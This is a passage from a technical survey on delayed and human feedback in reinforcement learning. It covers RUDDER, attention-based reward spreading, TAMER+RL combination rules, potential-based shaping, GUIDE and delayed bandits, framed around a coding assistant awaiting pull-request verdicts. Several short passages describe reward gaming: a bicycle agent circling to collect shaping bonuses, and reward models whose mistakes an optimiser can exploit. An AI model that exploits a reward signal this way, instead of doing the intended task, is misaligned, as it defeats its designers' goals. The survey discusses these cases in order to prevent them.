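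$$\tilde r_0 = g_0, \qquad \tilde r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}, \qquad \text{final correction} = R - g_T$$

Suppose the assistant earns 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The prediction is then the chance of passing, and a short episode might look like this:

| Event | Predicted chance of passing | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the bug report | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Opens the faulty file | 0.6 | +0.3 |
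| Edits an unrelated function | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Corrects the bug | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Tests pass | – | +0.1 |

The new rewards add up to 1, the same as the original reward. If the tests had failed, the final correction would have been −0.9 and the total would have been zero. The total matches the original reward however bad the predictions are, because every prediction except the last is added once and subtracted once, and the correction cancels the last one.

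Since every episode keeps its total, every policy keeps its expected return, and the best policy under the new rewards is also the best under the old ones. This guarantee requires $\gamma = 1$. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving a reward of 1 to 100 steps earlier would raise its discounted value from 0.37 to 1. The guarantee also doesn't mean the learner will find the best policy, or find it quickly. Poor predictions create spurious rewards at intermediate steps, a limitation that Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge.

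Good predictions make learning much easier. If they are perfect, future rewards average zero at every step, so the learner can judge an action by its average immediate reward. Any luck in the final result goes into the correction and does not affect the estimates for earlier actions. Early in training, however, the learner cannot distinguish luck from prediction errors.

RUDDER's predictor is an LSTM, a network with a memory, and its input is the change from one state to the next. Because it receives only changes, it has to store the important ones when they happen. If its input included the finished patch, it might predict the result from that alone and assign all the credit to the last step.

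Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on a grid where only the first two moves mattered. Moving up and then right lost 50 points immediately but gained 150 at the end, while any other start gained 50 immediately and nothing later. With a delay of 10 steps, RUDDER needed an average of 1,186 episodes to learn this, and Q-learning with traces needed 44,017. They left out Monte Carlo, which they expected to solve the task very fast, so the result shows an advantage only over methods that pass value back from later steps to earlier ones.

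Another comparison did include Monte Carlo. As the delay grew from 10 to 35 steps, Monte Carlo's average learning time rose from about 10,900 to 50,500 episodes and Q-learning's rose from 66,100 to 383,400, while RUDDER's stayed between 3,100 and 4,100. RUDDER's advantage was large. The paper describes it as exponential in the delay, but over this range Q-learning's time grew roughly as the delay to the power of 1.4.

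The evidence from more complex tasks is weaker. Adding RUDDER to PPO, a standard algorithm, made learning faster on 32 of 52 Atari games and slower on the other 20. Final scores were higher on 29 games and lower on 23. The gains were clearer on four games that the researchers had chosen because their rewards are delayed. In Bowling, RUDDER moved the reward from the end of the episode to the actions that steered the ball.

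A learned predictor can also be slow and erratic. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) compared a new version of RUDDER with a method that looks directly for causes, on a task where one decision determined the return 50 steps later. The causal method counts how often each part of the state changes after each action and gives credit only where the action makes a significant difference. Over 20 runs, it needed an average of 1,532 episodes, while RUDDER needed 3,327 and took 10,936 in its slowest run. However, the task's state was only a few numbers. For a language model operating simulated apps, Selvakumar replaced the causal test with a simple rule that credits actions which change something. The success rate was 46% with the rule and 35% without it, but each figure comes from a single training run.

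Other methods don't use predictions after every step. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that fits a reward to each state and action so that the rewards in an episode sum to its return, and another that divides the return equally among the steps.

*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts RUDDER to language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. GRPO, the usual training method, spreads the final reward evenly over the text. RREDCoT instead measures how much each segment raises the probability that the model assigns to a known correct answer and its worked solution. It scored higher than GRPO on four of five mathematics tests, including the 2024 AIME competition exam (90.8% against 85.0%), but slightly lower on the 2025 AIME. Training took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation.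 The method also needs a reference solution, which is common in mathematics datasets but may not exist for work that people judge by taste.

### Spreading a reward model's score over words

In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores a response only once it is complete. A response of 150 tokens (words or parts of words) involves 150 actions and earns one score. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide that score using numbers that the reward model has already computed. Its last layer gives each token an *attention weight*, which determines how much that token contributes to the representation behind the score. If $\omega_t$ is the weight of token $t$, scaled so that the weights sum to 1, and $R$ is the score, token $t$ earns

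$$\hat r_t = \beta\,\omega_t R + (1-\beta)\,R\cdot\mathbf{1}\{t \text{ is the last token}\}$$

If the score $R$ is 2 and $\beta = 1$, a token with 30% of the attention earns 0.6. The token rewards add up to $R$ for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so the best policy is again unchanged.

Chan and colleagues compared this with giving every token an equal share and with paying the whole score at the end. The average rewards during training were:

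| Task | By attention | Equal shares | All at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 | 6.60 | 7.21 |
| Summaries | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 | 6.44 | 5.78 |

On film reviews, the attention version matched the best reward from ordinary training in less than half as many steps. The gain on summaries was within the margin of error. In dialogue, equal shares achieved most of the improvement, even though they contain no information about which tokens mattered. When the researchers forced the film reviews to be longer, ordinary training often collapsed, while all the versions that spread the score remained stable. For long responses, much of the benefit seems to come from spreading the score, regardless of how it is divided.

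An automated judge preferred the attention-trained dialogue model's responses to the ordinarily trained model's 69% of the time. This is better evidence than the reward, because a method that is better at optimising a reward model may also be better at exploiting its mistakes.

Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the score. In the debugging example, RUDDER gave the unrelated edit a reward of −0.1, whereas an attention-based method would have rewarded it along with everything else.

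Ielanskyi and colleagues speculate that attention weights add little, because ordinary training already emphasises the tokens that most influenced the output. They analysed the model that wrote the text, whereas Chan and colleagues took attention weights from the reward model, which is trained on human preferences. When Chan and colleagues tried the writing model's attention on film reviews, it did little better than dividing the reward equally. Both results are consistent with the idea that useful weights need some information about what earned the reward.

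### When the learner cannot see the present state

A late reward leaves the learner unsure only of how well it did, but a late observation leaves it unsure of its current situation. A robot whose camera images arrive half a second late has to choose its next movement from an old picture. Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Strongly Delayed Feedback Through Auxiliary Short Delays*, treat this as a separate problem because the last observed state no longer contains everything the learner needs to predict what happens next.

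The standard remedy is for the learner to choose its actions based on an *augmented state*. With a delay of $\Delta$ steps, this consists of the last state it observed, $s_{t-\Delta}$, and the $\Delta$ actions it has taken since. From these, the learner can estimate where the robot is now. But the number of augmented states, $|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|^{\Delta}$, grows exponentially with the delay. A robot with 100 positions and 4 possible moves has about 102,000 augmented states at a delay of 5 steps and 105 million at a delay of 10.

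Wu and colleagues make long delays easier to learn with by also learning the task with a shorter delay. Every state becomes visible eventually, so the learner can use its records to reconstruct the information it would have had with a delay of, for example, 5 steps instead of 10. It learns values for this smaller problem and uses them to train the policy for the longer delay. A shorter auxiliary delay makes learning faster, but in a random environment it can discard too much information about the real task, so the best auxiliary delay varies.

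Another approach is to estimate the present state and then act as if there were no delay. Earlier methods predicted one step at a time, feeding each prediction into the next, so errors accumulated. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) avoids this by predicting all the unseen states at once.

Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, merge augmented states that imply the same current state. If a robot on an open grid moves left and then up, it reaches the same square as if it had moved up and then left, so the learner can treat the two histories as one. When actions have fully predictable effects, merging leaves no more states than the problem would have without a delay. With a delay of 20 steps, their method had the highest average score on all six simulated robot tasks. On HalfCheetah,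 a running task, it scored 4,089, the next best method scored 2,861, and one that learned directly from augmented states scored 111. A standard learner with no delay scored 8,608, more than twice the best score with the delay. Lee and colleagues assume that the delay never varies, and the version they tested is exact only when the effects of actions are predictable.

None of these methods helps when a maintainer's verdict arrives late. The coding assistant can already see the current files, so adding its last hundred commands to the state would only give it more to learn.

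### What redistribution can do for a late human score

Return decomposition is more relevant to the pull request, since a verdict on a patch is one score for perhaps a hundred actions. A good predictor could divide that score between finding the faulty file, fixing the bug and making an unnecessary edit. It could also keep some irrelevant rejections, such as those that Peralta and colleagues traced to workflow constraints, from distorting what the learner learns. If nothing in an episode reveals such a constraint, the predictor cannot account for it, so the prediction error goes into the final correction and is not assigned to a particular edit.

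But the predictor has to learn from episodes with known scores, and these are scarce at first. At 20 pull requests a day, submitting the 1,186 episodes that RUDDER needed in the small grid would take 59 days, and the last verdict would arrive two weeks later. Real software is much more complicated than the grid, though a predictor already trained on code might need fewer examples.

By then the assistant's policy will probably have changed, so it needs *off-policy* learning, which improves one policy using the behaviour of another. Q-learning can do this because it values the next step by the best available action, whatever the older version did. A common version of Q-learning with traces resets them whenever the recorded action differs from the one the learner now considers best. If one action in five differs, the final reward in the ten-step chain reaches the first action in 13% of episodes.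 *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that TDC, an off-policy form of temporal-difference learning, converges with traces. The proof requires the older policy to have had some chance of taking every action in every state, so it would not cover an assistant that had never attempted a rewrite.

*Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026) examines rewards that arrive $k$ steps late. A learner that stops updating when the episode ends never processes the last $k$ rewards, including the one for reaching the goal. One remedy is to store each state and action until the reward for that step arrives. The assistant must likewise keep the full record of each pull request until its scores arrive, which means keeping it for at least two weeks.

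Redistribution changes which steps receive a score, but it cannot make the score arrive sooner. Chan and colleagues' method can reward every token as soon as the response is complete because the score it divides comes from a reward model, which was trained on human judgements collected before this stage of training began. A trained RUDDER predictor could likewise give out its predictions as rewards for a new patch on the day the assistant submits it. Until the maintainer decides, however, there is no final correction, so the total is only the predictor's guess and the guarantee about the best policy does not apply.

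## Rules for combining human feedback with environment reward

Suppose 80% of the coding assistant's rewrites and 70% of its minimal fixes pass the tests, while maintainers merge 30% of the rewrites and 45% of the minimal fixes. A learner that adds the two signals, with a weight of $\beta$ on the human one, scores a rewrite at $0.8 + 0.3\beta$ and a minimal fix at $0.7 + 0.45\beta$. Rewrites score higher if $\beta$ is below 2/3, and minimal fixes score higher if it is above.

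The right $\beta$ depends on what the developers want, so they can't find it by collecting more data. If they want patches that pass the tests, rewrites are better, and the maintainers' opinions only help the assistant find good patches sooner. In that case $\beta$ can start high but must end up below 2/3. If they want patches that maintainers accept, minimal fixes are better and $\beta$ must end up above 2/3. If they want some of each, $\beta$ is the rate at which they would trade one for the other, and it shouldn't change during training.

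The designer of a combination rule therefore has to decide whether human feedback defines the goal or only guides the search for a goal that the environment defines. Research on such rules has mostly assumed that the environment defines the goal. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, called the task reward "flawless by definition", since it determines which behaviour counts as best. They described human feedback as rich in information but flawed, because trainers make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. Treating the task reward as flawless is reasonable for a game with a score, but much less so for the coding assistant, whose tests are an imperfect substitute for the maintainers' judgement.

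### Four ways to use a model of approval

TAMER agents usually learned faster than agents that used the task reward, but they levelled off at a lower performance. Knox and Stone wanted the fast start without the low ceiling, so they developed TAMER+RL. In the sequential version, a person first trains a TAMER agent, which produces a fixed model $\hat H(s,a)$ of the trainer's approval. Sarsa(λ) then learns from the task reward with help from that model. After trying eight ways of giving this help in 2010, Knox and Stone examined the four most successful more closely in 2012:

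| Rule | Formula | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | $R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \beta \hat H(s,a)$ | Rewards |
| Q augmentation | $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \beta \hat H(s,a)$ | Choosing actions and updating values |
| Action biasing | $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \beta \hat H(s,a)$ | Choosing actions only |
| Control sharing | Take $\arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$ with probability $\min(\beta,1)$ | Choosing actions only |

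With every rule except Q augmentation, $\beta$ shrinks by a fixed factor after each episode. In the 2010 experiments the factor was 0.98, which leaves $\beta$ at 13% of its original value after 100 episodes.

Suppose the learner values going left at −20 and right at −21, the trainer's model gives left −1 and right +1, and $\beta$ is 2. With action biasing, the totals are −22 and −19, so the learner goes right. It then updates its values with the real reward of −1 for the step. With reward shaping, it still goes left at first, because its stored values haven't changed. When it does try going right, it receives +1 instead of −1, which raises its estimates for that action and for the actions that led to it. As $\beta$ shrinks, the learner has to unlearn those inflated values. Q augmentation also sends the learner right immediately, but it uses the totals in updates too. With control sharing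 at $\beta = 0.3$, the trainer's model chooses 30% of the moves, however strong or weak its preference.

The 2012 experiments used two tasks. In Mountain Car, Sarsa(λ) ran for 500 episodes with help from one of two trainers' models, one typical and the other the best of 19. In Cart Pole, the learner moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up. One of the researchers trained the model for this task, and each run lasted 150 episodes. A rule was fully successful only if it beat both Sarsa(λ) alone and the trainer's model alone, over the whole run and at its end.

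Action biasing and control sharing succeeded fully on both tasks. Q augmentation succeeded fully only on Cart Pole, where it earned significantly less reward than the other two. Reward shaping improved on Sarsa(λ) on Mountain Car but made no significant difference on Cart Pole, even at its best weight.

Comparing the rules only at their best weights favours those that need careful tuning, because the best weight isn't known in advance. Knox and Stone therefore also compared the rules at their worst weights, and checked how wide the range of helpful weights was and whether the same weights helped on both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping. Action biasing still needs a weight that suits the size of the task's values. In a later experiment, Knox and Stone capped its weight $\beta$ at 100 for Mountain Car and 200 for Cart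 Pole. For control sharing, where $\beta$ sets a probability, the caps were 2 and 1.

Rules did better the more directly they changed the choice of actions, and worse the more they changed the value updates. This makes sense if the environment defines the goal, because the learner can try the actions the trainer recommends while still recording the environment reward they produce. However, the evidence comes from two small control tasks and one learning algorithm.

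Human guidance seems to have improved the final result as well as the speed of learning. In 2010, Knox and Stone ran Sarsa(λ) alone for 1,000 episodes, and it still did worse than most of the rules that had beaten it after 500. A weight that shrinks by 2% per episode has almost vanished after 500 episodes, so the trainer was no longer choosing the actions by then. Early guidance had probably led the learner to good solutions it would otherwise have missed.

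### Raising human influence where training was recent

In sequential TAMER+RL, the person must finish giving feedback before the agent starts using the task reward. The simultaneous version lets a trainer step in at any time. If the weight on human feedback, $\beta$, only shrank, a trainer who arrived late would have little influence, but a high weight everywhere would override good behaviour in situations the trainer had never commented on. Knox and Stone therefore calculated a separate $\beta$ for each situation, based on how recently the trainer had been active in similar ones.

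The learner describes a situation by features $f_i$ between 0 and 1 and keeps a trace $e_i$ for each feature. Traces grow while the trainer is active and shrink by a constant factor at all other steps. The weight is an average of the traces, in which the features that are active now count most:

$$\text{during training: } e_i \leftarrow \min(1,\; e_i + 0.2 f_i), \qquad \beta = c\,\frac{\sum_i e_i f_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

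Suppose the cap $c$ is 100 and three features have traces of 0.9, 0.5 and 0. Then $\beta$ is 77 when the features are 1, 0.5 and 0, and 17 when they are 0, 0.5 and 1. The trainer's model thus has much more influence in the first situation, which resembles recent training. If the trainer leaves, both values of $\beta$ fall towards zero and the learner goes back to relying on the task reward.

The influence of the trainer's model grows gradually because giving it full control at once would hide what the agent has already learned. A trainer who arrives halfway through needs to see this to praise the good parts and criticise the rest.

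Both action biasing and control sharing beat Sarsa(λ) on both tasks, whether training began at the start or after 20 to 25 episodes. Even in the least clear case, control sharing on Cart Pole with a late start, the reward was almost twice that of Sarsa(λ). But one of the researchers did all the training, and each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance.

Agents trained from the first episode earned the most reward over a whole run. Knox and Stone also tested whether an agent that had practised alone should start again from scratch when a trainer arrives. They compared agents with and without earlier practice over the same number of episodes after training began. Those with earlier practice did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the other, so starting again would have had no benefit.

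This method raises the traces for whatever situation the agent is in while the trainer is active, but by day 14 the assistant is working on a different bug. To handle verdicts on pull requests, the method would have to retrieve the features of the patch under review and raise their traces instead.

### How a human bonus can change the best policy

Another problem with reward shaping is that, if $\beta$ doesn't shrink to zero, the learner may settle on behaviour that earns a large bonus but never completes the task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a university lecture (Klassen, 2016), gives an example. A bicycle rider moves between squares, receiving −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal. To encourage progress, a designer adds 3 to each move towards the goal, so a forward move now earns 2 while a backward move still earns −1. The rider can then go back and forth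 forever, gaining 1 per round trip, and after 100 round trips will have earned as much as the reward for reaching the goal.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. A lecture from Brown University (2024) describes a similar risk for a soccer robot that earns a bonus for getting the ball, since the bonuses could outweigh the reward for scoring. A human trainer could easily create such a loop by praising every approach and staying silent when the agent retreats.

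Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state a score $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and pays the learner the discounted change in potential:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

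If the potential is zero once the task is over, the bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no action can change. In each state $s$, the bonus lowers the long-run value of every action by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the same. In the bicycle example, let the potential rise by 3 with each square. A forward move then earns 2 and a backward move loses 4, so a round trip loses 2, as it did without the bonus. RUDDER relies on the same cancellation, but potential-based shaping also works with a discount factor below 1. Ng and colleagues proved that no other form of bonus gives this guarantee without further knowledge of the task.

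Human feedback doesn't fit this form well, because trainers mostly judge actions, while potentials are assigned to states. One of Knox and Stone's eight rules used the highest approval the model predicted in each state as that state's potential, and it had less effect than any other rule. Knox and Stone suggested that a trainer's feedback indicates which action is better in a given state but little about how good the state itself is. This agrees with COACH, which treats feedback as an advantage, a quantity that leaves out the value of the state.

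Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, examined a 2015 method that tried to turn any advice into a potential. It learns a potential $\Phi(s,a)$ for each state and action, using the negative of the advice as a reward:

$$\Phi(s,a) \approx -R^{\text{advice}}(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a) \approx R^{\text{advice}}(s,a)$$

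The second expression is the bonus that the learner receives. Once $\Phi$ has converged, the bonus equals the original advice, so the learner is again receiving an arbitrary bonus. The 2015 experiments didn't reveal the flaw because they used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restored the best policy, but with this correction, good advice no longer sped up learning.

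Policy invariant explicit shaping steers action choices towards the advice at first, then gradually reduces this influence to zero. In experiments, it sped up learning when the advice was good and still reached the best policy when the advice was misleading. It is similar to action biasing with a shrinking weight, which worked best in Knox and Stone's experiments ten years earlier.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, ranks methods by the guarantee that still holds after later scrutiny, and puts the 2015 method in the lowest of five grades. Bahrpeyma also warns that a proof about potentials doesn't show that a neural-network learner with stored experience will meet the proof's conditions. For example, a learner that stores only the sum of the two rewards will keep training on bonuses scaled by the old $\beta$ after $\beta$ has fallen.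 Storing the two rewards separately lets it recalculate the sum with the current $\beta$.

### Separate estimates or a single sum

DQN-TAMER applies action biasing to its two separate estimates, $\hat Q$ for the long-run task reward and $\hat H$ for human approval:

$$a = \arg\max_a \big[\alpha_q\, \hat Q(s,a) + \alpha_h\, \hat H(s,a)\big]$$

Both weights start at 1. At every step, the learner multiplies $\alpha_h$ by 0.9999, which halves it after about 6,900 steps and reduces it to 5% after 30,000. In the 8-by-8 maze, an agent that wanders for the full 1,000 steps per episode reaches 30,000 steps in 30 episodes, while one that needs 10 steps to reach the goal would take 3,000 episodes. A struggling agent therefore loses its human guidance in fewer episodes than a competent one.

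Arakawa and colleagues compared DQN-TAMER with three other methods: learning from the task reward alone, adding the feedback to the task reward, and Deep TAMER, which uses only the feedback. Besides the delays described earlier, they tested infrequent feedback and feedback that stopped. Less frequent feedback hurt every method that used feedback, Deep TAMER the most.

In a further test, the simulated observer left after 30 episodes. The agent knew its coordinates in one version of the maze and saw only the eight squares around it in a harder version. The researchers also used Taxi, a game on a 5-by-5 grid in which the agent collects a passenger from one of four places and delivers them to another, so the best direction changes once the passenger is on board. DQN-TAMER did best in all these tests. Deep TAMER stopped improving when the feedback ended, but DQN-TAMER kept learning from the task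 reward.

These results support fading out human feedback where the environment defines the goal, but the experiments didn't include an observer who wanted something different from the game's score. The simulated observer approved every move towards the target. This approval is usually correct, but it is sometimes wrong near a wall, where the agent may have to move away from the target first.

GUIDE uses a simpler rule, in which the learner adds the human value to the environment reward at every step, with no separate weight:

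$$r_t = r_t^{\text{human}} + r_t^{\text{env}}$$

Zhang and colleagues add the human feedback to the environment reward, partly because any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can use the sum. They compare this to reward shaping, but the feedback values aren't differences in a potential function between states, so adding them may change which policy is best.

The scale of the rewards gives some protection in GUIDE's maze games. The environment reward is −1 for each step and 10 for finding the target, and the trainer's values lie between −1 and 1. Even constant full approval only cancels the step penalty, so an agent can't gain by going round in circles. It may still choose a worse route. Suppose a trainer gives −1 at every step of a 5-step route to the target and 1 at every step of a 20-step route. Without discounting, the environment rewards total 5 for the short route and −10 for the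 long one. Adding the trainer's values changes the totals to 0 and 10, so the agent will take the long route.

Feedback from Zhang and colleagues' 50 recruits doesn't seem to have misled the agents much, as measured by environment reward. In the maze games, GUIDE reached the level of ordinary reinforcement learning in half the training time. In one of these games, GUIDE agents explored more efficiently than ordinary learners after two minutes of feedback, though both later approached the same rate of exploration. In Bowling, all the methods performed about equally well. The 15 people who scored best on a set of cognitive tests trained better agents than the group as a whole.

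### When the person leaves

GUIDE doesn't fade out the human reward. Once the trainer stops giving feedback, a network trained to imitate them supplies it instead, so the agent keeps pursuing the sum of the environment's reward and the network's fixed estimate of the trainer's feedback. The researchers set aside one trajectory in five to check that the network isn't just memorising its training data.

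A fixed copy of a trainer's opinions causes trouble if those opinions changed while the network was learning them. If a trainer praised exploration in minute two and criticised it in minute nine, a network that predicts the raw values will tend towards an average of the two standards. Pref-GUIDE's five-second comparisons are meant to avoid this. Ji and Chen tested them by continuing the agents' training without the trainers for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the maze games.

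With data from the 15 people who scored best on the cognitive tests, Pref-GUIDE beat GUIDE in all three games. With data from all 50 people, it fell slightly below GUIDE in Find Treasure, one of the maze games. Comparing nearby moments corrects for drift in a trainer's standard but not for inattention.

For a second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, Ji and Chen trained a separate reward model on each person's data and had all 50 models vote on which of two clips was better. The size of the majority determined how strong a preference the final reward model learned. This version performed best in all three games, and almost as well with all 50 people as with the top 15. In both maze games, it beat a reward designed by experts, which Zhang and colleagues had considered an upper limit for their method.

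In Bowling, training one reward model on everyone's data worked better than voting, but it worked worse in the maze games, where different people's labels for similar behaviour conflicted. Voting can reduce the effect of one person's errors, but it would preserve an error that most of the trainers shared. It also requires many trainers for one task.

Neither study included an agent that had a trainer for ten minutes and then learned from the environment reward alone. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much the agents gained from continuing to imitate the trainer and how much from the initial training. Both studies also measured success by the games' own scores, so they don't show whether the agents behaved more as their trainers wished.

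### When human influence should fade

Fading out the human feedback is sound if the environment reward is the true goal. The trainer's errors then affect only the early part of training, and the learner ends up with values based on that reward. If human judgement is the true goal, fading removes the signal the learner should follow.

In the example of the two kinds of patch, suppose $\beta$ starts at 2 and falls by 2% after each round of training. The assistant prefers minimal fixes for 54 rounds, then switches to rewrites in round 55, when $\beta$ drops below 2/3. The learner's data and rule are the same whichever goal is intended, but the switch raises the success rate from 70% to 80% if the goal is passing tests and lowers it from 45% to 30% if the goal is the maintainers' approval.

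Two recent studies of robots that learn from a person's brain signals differ on how heavily to weight the human feedback. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a weight of 0.3 gave the best results. With weights of 0.4 or more, performance improved early, then levelled off or declined as the robot became too cautious. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), the highest of three weights, 0.7, worked best. The tasks and the accuracy of the decoded signals may explain the difference, so neither number is a useful default. Although the overly cautious robot did worse by the task's score, the first study notes that such caution could be desirable where safety matters.

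The second study suggests starting with a low human weight, to encourage exploration, and raising it later to emphasise human preferences. This is the reverse of fading, and it suits both late feedback and projects whose goal is human approval. At about 100 actions per pull request, the coding assistant takes 28,000 actions before the first verdict arrives, and by then DQN-TAMER's schedule would have cut the human weight to 6%. A schedule for late feedback should depend on how many verdicts have arrived, not on how many steps the agent has taken.

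If the maintainers define the goal, the developers can instead use verdicts as the reward and test results as guidance. One way is to make the share of passing tests a potential. The assistant then earns a bonus when an edit makes a test pass and loses reward equal to the final potential when it submits the patch. This helps it learn which edits matter without making test results part of the goal. But the bonuses and the final deduction add up to the same total for every patch that starts from the same code, so until a verdict arrives they give the assistant no reason to prefer one finished patch to another.

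Action biasing with the roles swapped does help during the wait. The assistant chooses the action with the highest $\hat Q_{\text{verdict}} + \beta\,\hat Q_{\text{test}}$. Before any verdicts arrive, the first term is the same for all actions, so the choice depends on the test term and the assistant submits mostly rewrites. Once it has accurate estimates of the merge rates, it will switch to minimal fixes when $\beta$ falls below 1.5. How quickly $\beta$ should fall depends on how reliable the verdicts are. In the meantime, the assistant must submit some minimal fixes even though rewrites do better on the tests, because otherwise it could not learn from the verdicts that maintainers prefer minimal fixes.

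## The cost of waiting and the bias of feedback that has not yet arrived

Suppose the project has no automated tests, so the coding assistant learns only from the maintainers' verdicts. Delay then means fewer merged patches, because the assistant keeps submitting patches before it knows which kind the maintainers prefer. If the assistant treats silence as disapproval, delay can also lead it to misjudge which kind is better.

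### What delay costs when averages are stable

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows how to adapt a bandit algorithm designed for immediate feedback. An outer program keeps a queue of unused verdicts for each option. When the original algorithm chooses a rewrite, the program gives it a verdict from the queue for rewrites. If that queue is empty, the program submits rewrites until a verdict on one arrives. The original algorithm therefore runs as if feedback were immediate. It may receive verdicts out of order, but this makes no difference if each option's average verdict is stable and the delay doesn't depend on the verdict.

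The only extra cost comes from submissions made while waiting. If option $a$ pays $\Delta_a$ less than the best option on average, and $G_a$ is the largest number of its verdicts outstanding at any time, then

$$R_T \le R_T^{\text{no delay}} + \sum_a \Delta_a\, \mathbb{E}[G_a]$$

With up to 280 verdicts outstanding and 0.15 merges lost per rewrite, as before, the assistant loses at most 42 merges to the delay. This limit is the same after one year or ten. It depends on the number of outstanding verdicts and not directly on the number of days, so an assistant that submitted one patch a day with the same 14-day wait would lose at most 2.1 merges.

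Each option can have its own backlog, so the delay term in this bound grows with the number of options, $K$. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, showed that successive elimination avoids this growth. It takes turns among the options and drops any that are clearly worse, so the options wait for feedback at the same time. UCB, a standard algorithm that always picks the option with the highest plausible average, does not avoid the growth because it can keep picking one poor option for a whole delay before moving on to the next. To get 50 verdicts on each of 10 options with 280 outstanding, UCB may need 3,300 submissions, while successive elimination needs about 780.

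Their bound also depends on a quantile of the delay instead of its mean. If a fraction $q$ of the feedback arrives within $d(q)$ rounds, the regret is at most of order

$$\min_q \left\{ \frac{R_T^{\text{no delay}}}{q} + d(q) \right\}$$

Setting $q = 1/2$ roughly doubles the ordinary regret and adds the median delay, even if the slower half of the feedback takes arbitrarily long or never arrives.

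Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, extended these results to options that share features, such as a patch's length and the number of files it changes, so a verdict on one patch gives information about others. They proved that the reward lost to delay is proportional to the largest mean delay of any option, however many features there are. The best earlier bound grew as $n^{3/2}$, where $n$ is the number of features.

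These algorithms come close to the best achievable regret, but computing the exactly optimal choice is much harder. Guha, Munagala and Pál (2010), in *Multi-Armed Bandit Problems with Delayed Feedback*, note that an optimal Bayesian learner must track which past choices have not yet produced results. The number of possible combinations doubles with every extra round of delay.

### When the averages can change

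Maintainers' preferences may change, for example when a new lead takes over or a release approaches. Theorists allow for any such change by letting an adversary set the loss of each option in each round.

For this case, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of an ordinary algorithm, and each copy waits for its own feedback before it acts again. A fixed delay of $d$ rounds requires $d+1$ copies, each of which learns from only $T/(d+1)$ rounds. Since one copy's regret over $N$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{KN}$, the total is

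$$(d+1)\sqrt{\frac{KT}{d+1}} = \sqrt{(d+1)KT}$$

In *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016) reduced this to order $\sqrt{(K+d)T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and showed that no algorithm can do substantially better. They used a single copy of Exp3, which picks options at random but favours those with low past losses, and updated it whenever a loss arrived. Their proof bounds how much the probability of choosing each option can change in $d$ rounds.

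The $K$ appears in this rate because the learner sees the loss of only one option in each round, which leads to regret of about $\sqrt{KT}$ even without a delay. The $d$ would remain even if the learner eventually saw every option's loss. An adversary can keep the losses constant for a block of $d+1$ rounds and then draw new ones, so the learner gets no feedback on a block until it is over. The learner in effect makes $T/(d+1)$ separate decisions, each with losses $d+1$ times as large. Its regret is then of order $(d+1)\sqrt{T/(d+1)} = \sqrt{(d+1)T}$.

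For two kinds of patch and a year of 7,300 submissions, the rate is about 120 without a delay and 1,430 with 280 outstanding verdicts. Both figures omit constants, so only their ratio means much. Over ten years both figures roughly triple, whereas with stable averages the delay never loses the assistant more than 42 merges. Real maintainers are probably much closer to the stable case, since they don't choose their preferences to defeat the assistant. *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) shows that early observations can sometimes reduce the loss from delay even with adversarial changes, as the next section explains.

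### Rewards that arrive summed and unlabelled

A project might publish how many of the assistant's patches it merged each day without saying which ones. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem, in which the learner sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive in each round. Its algorithm chooses one option for a long stretch, so that most of the rewards arriving in that time come from that option.

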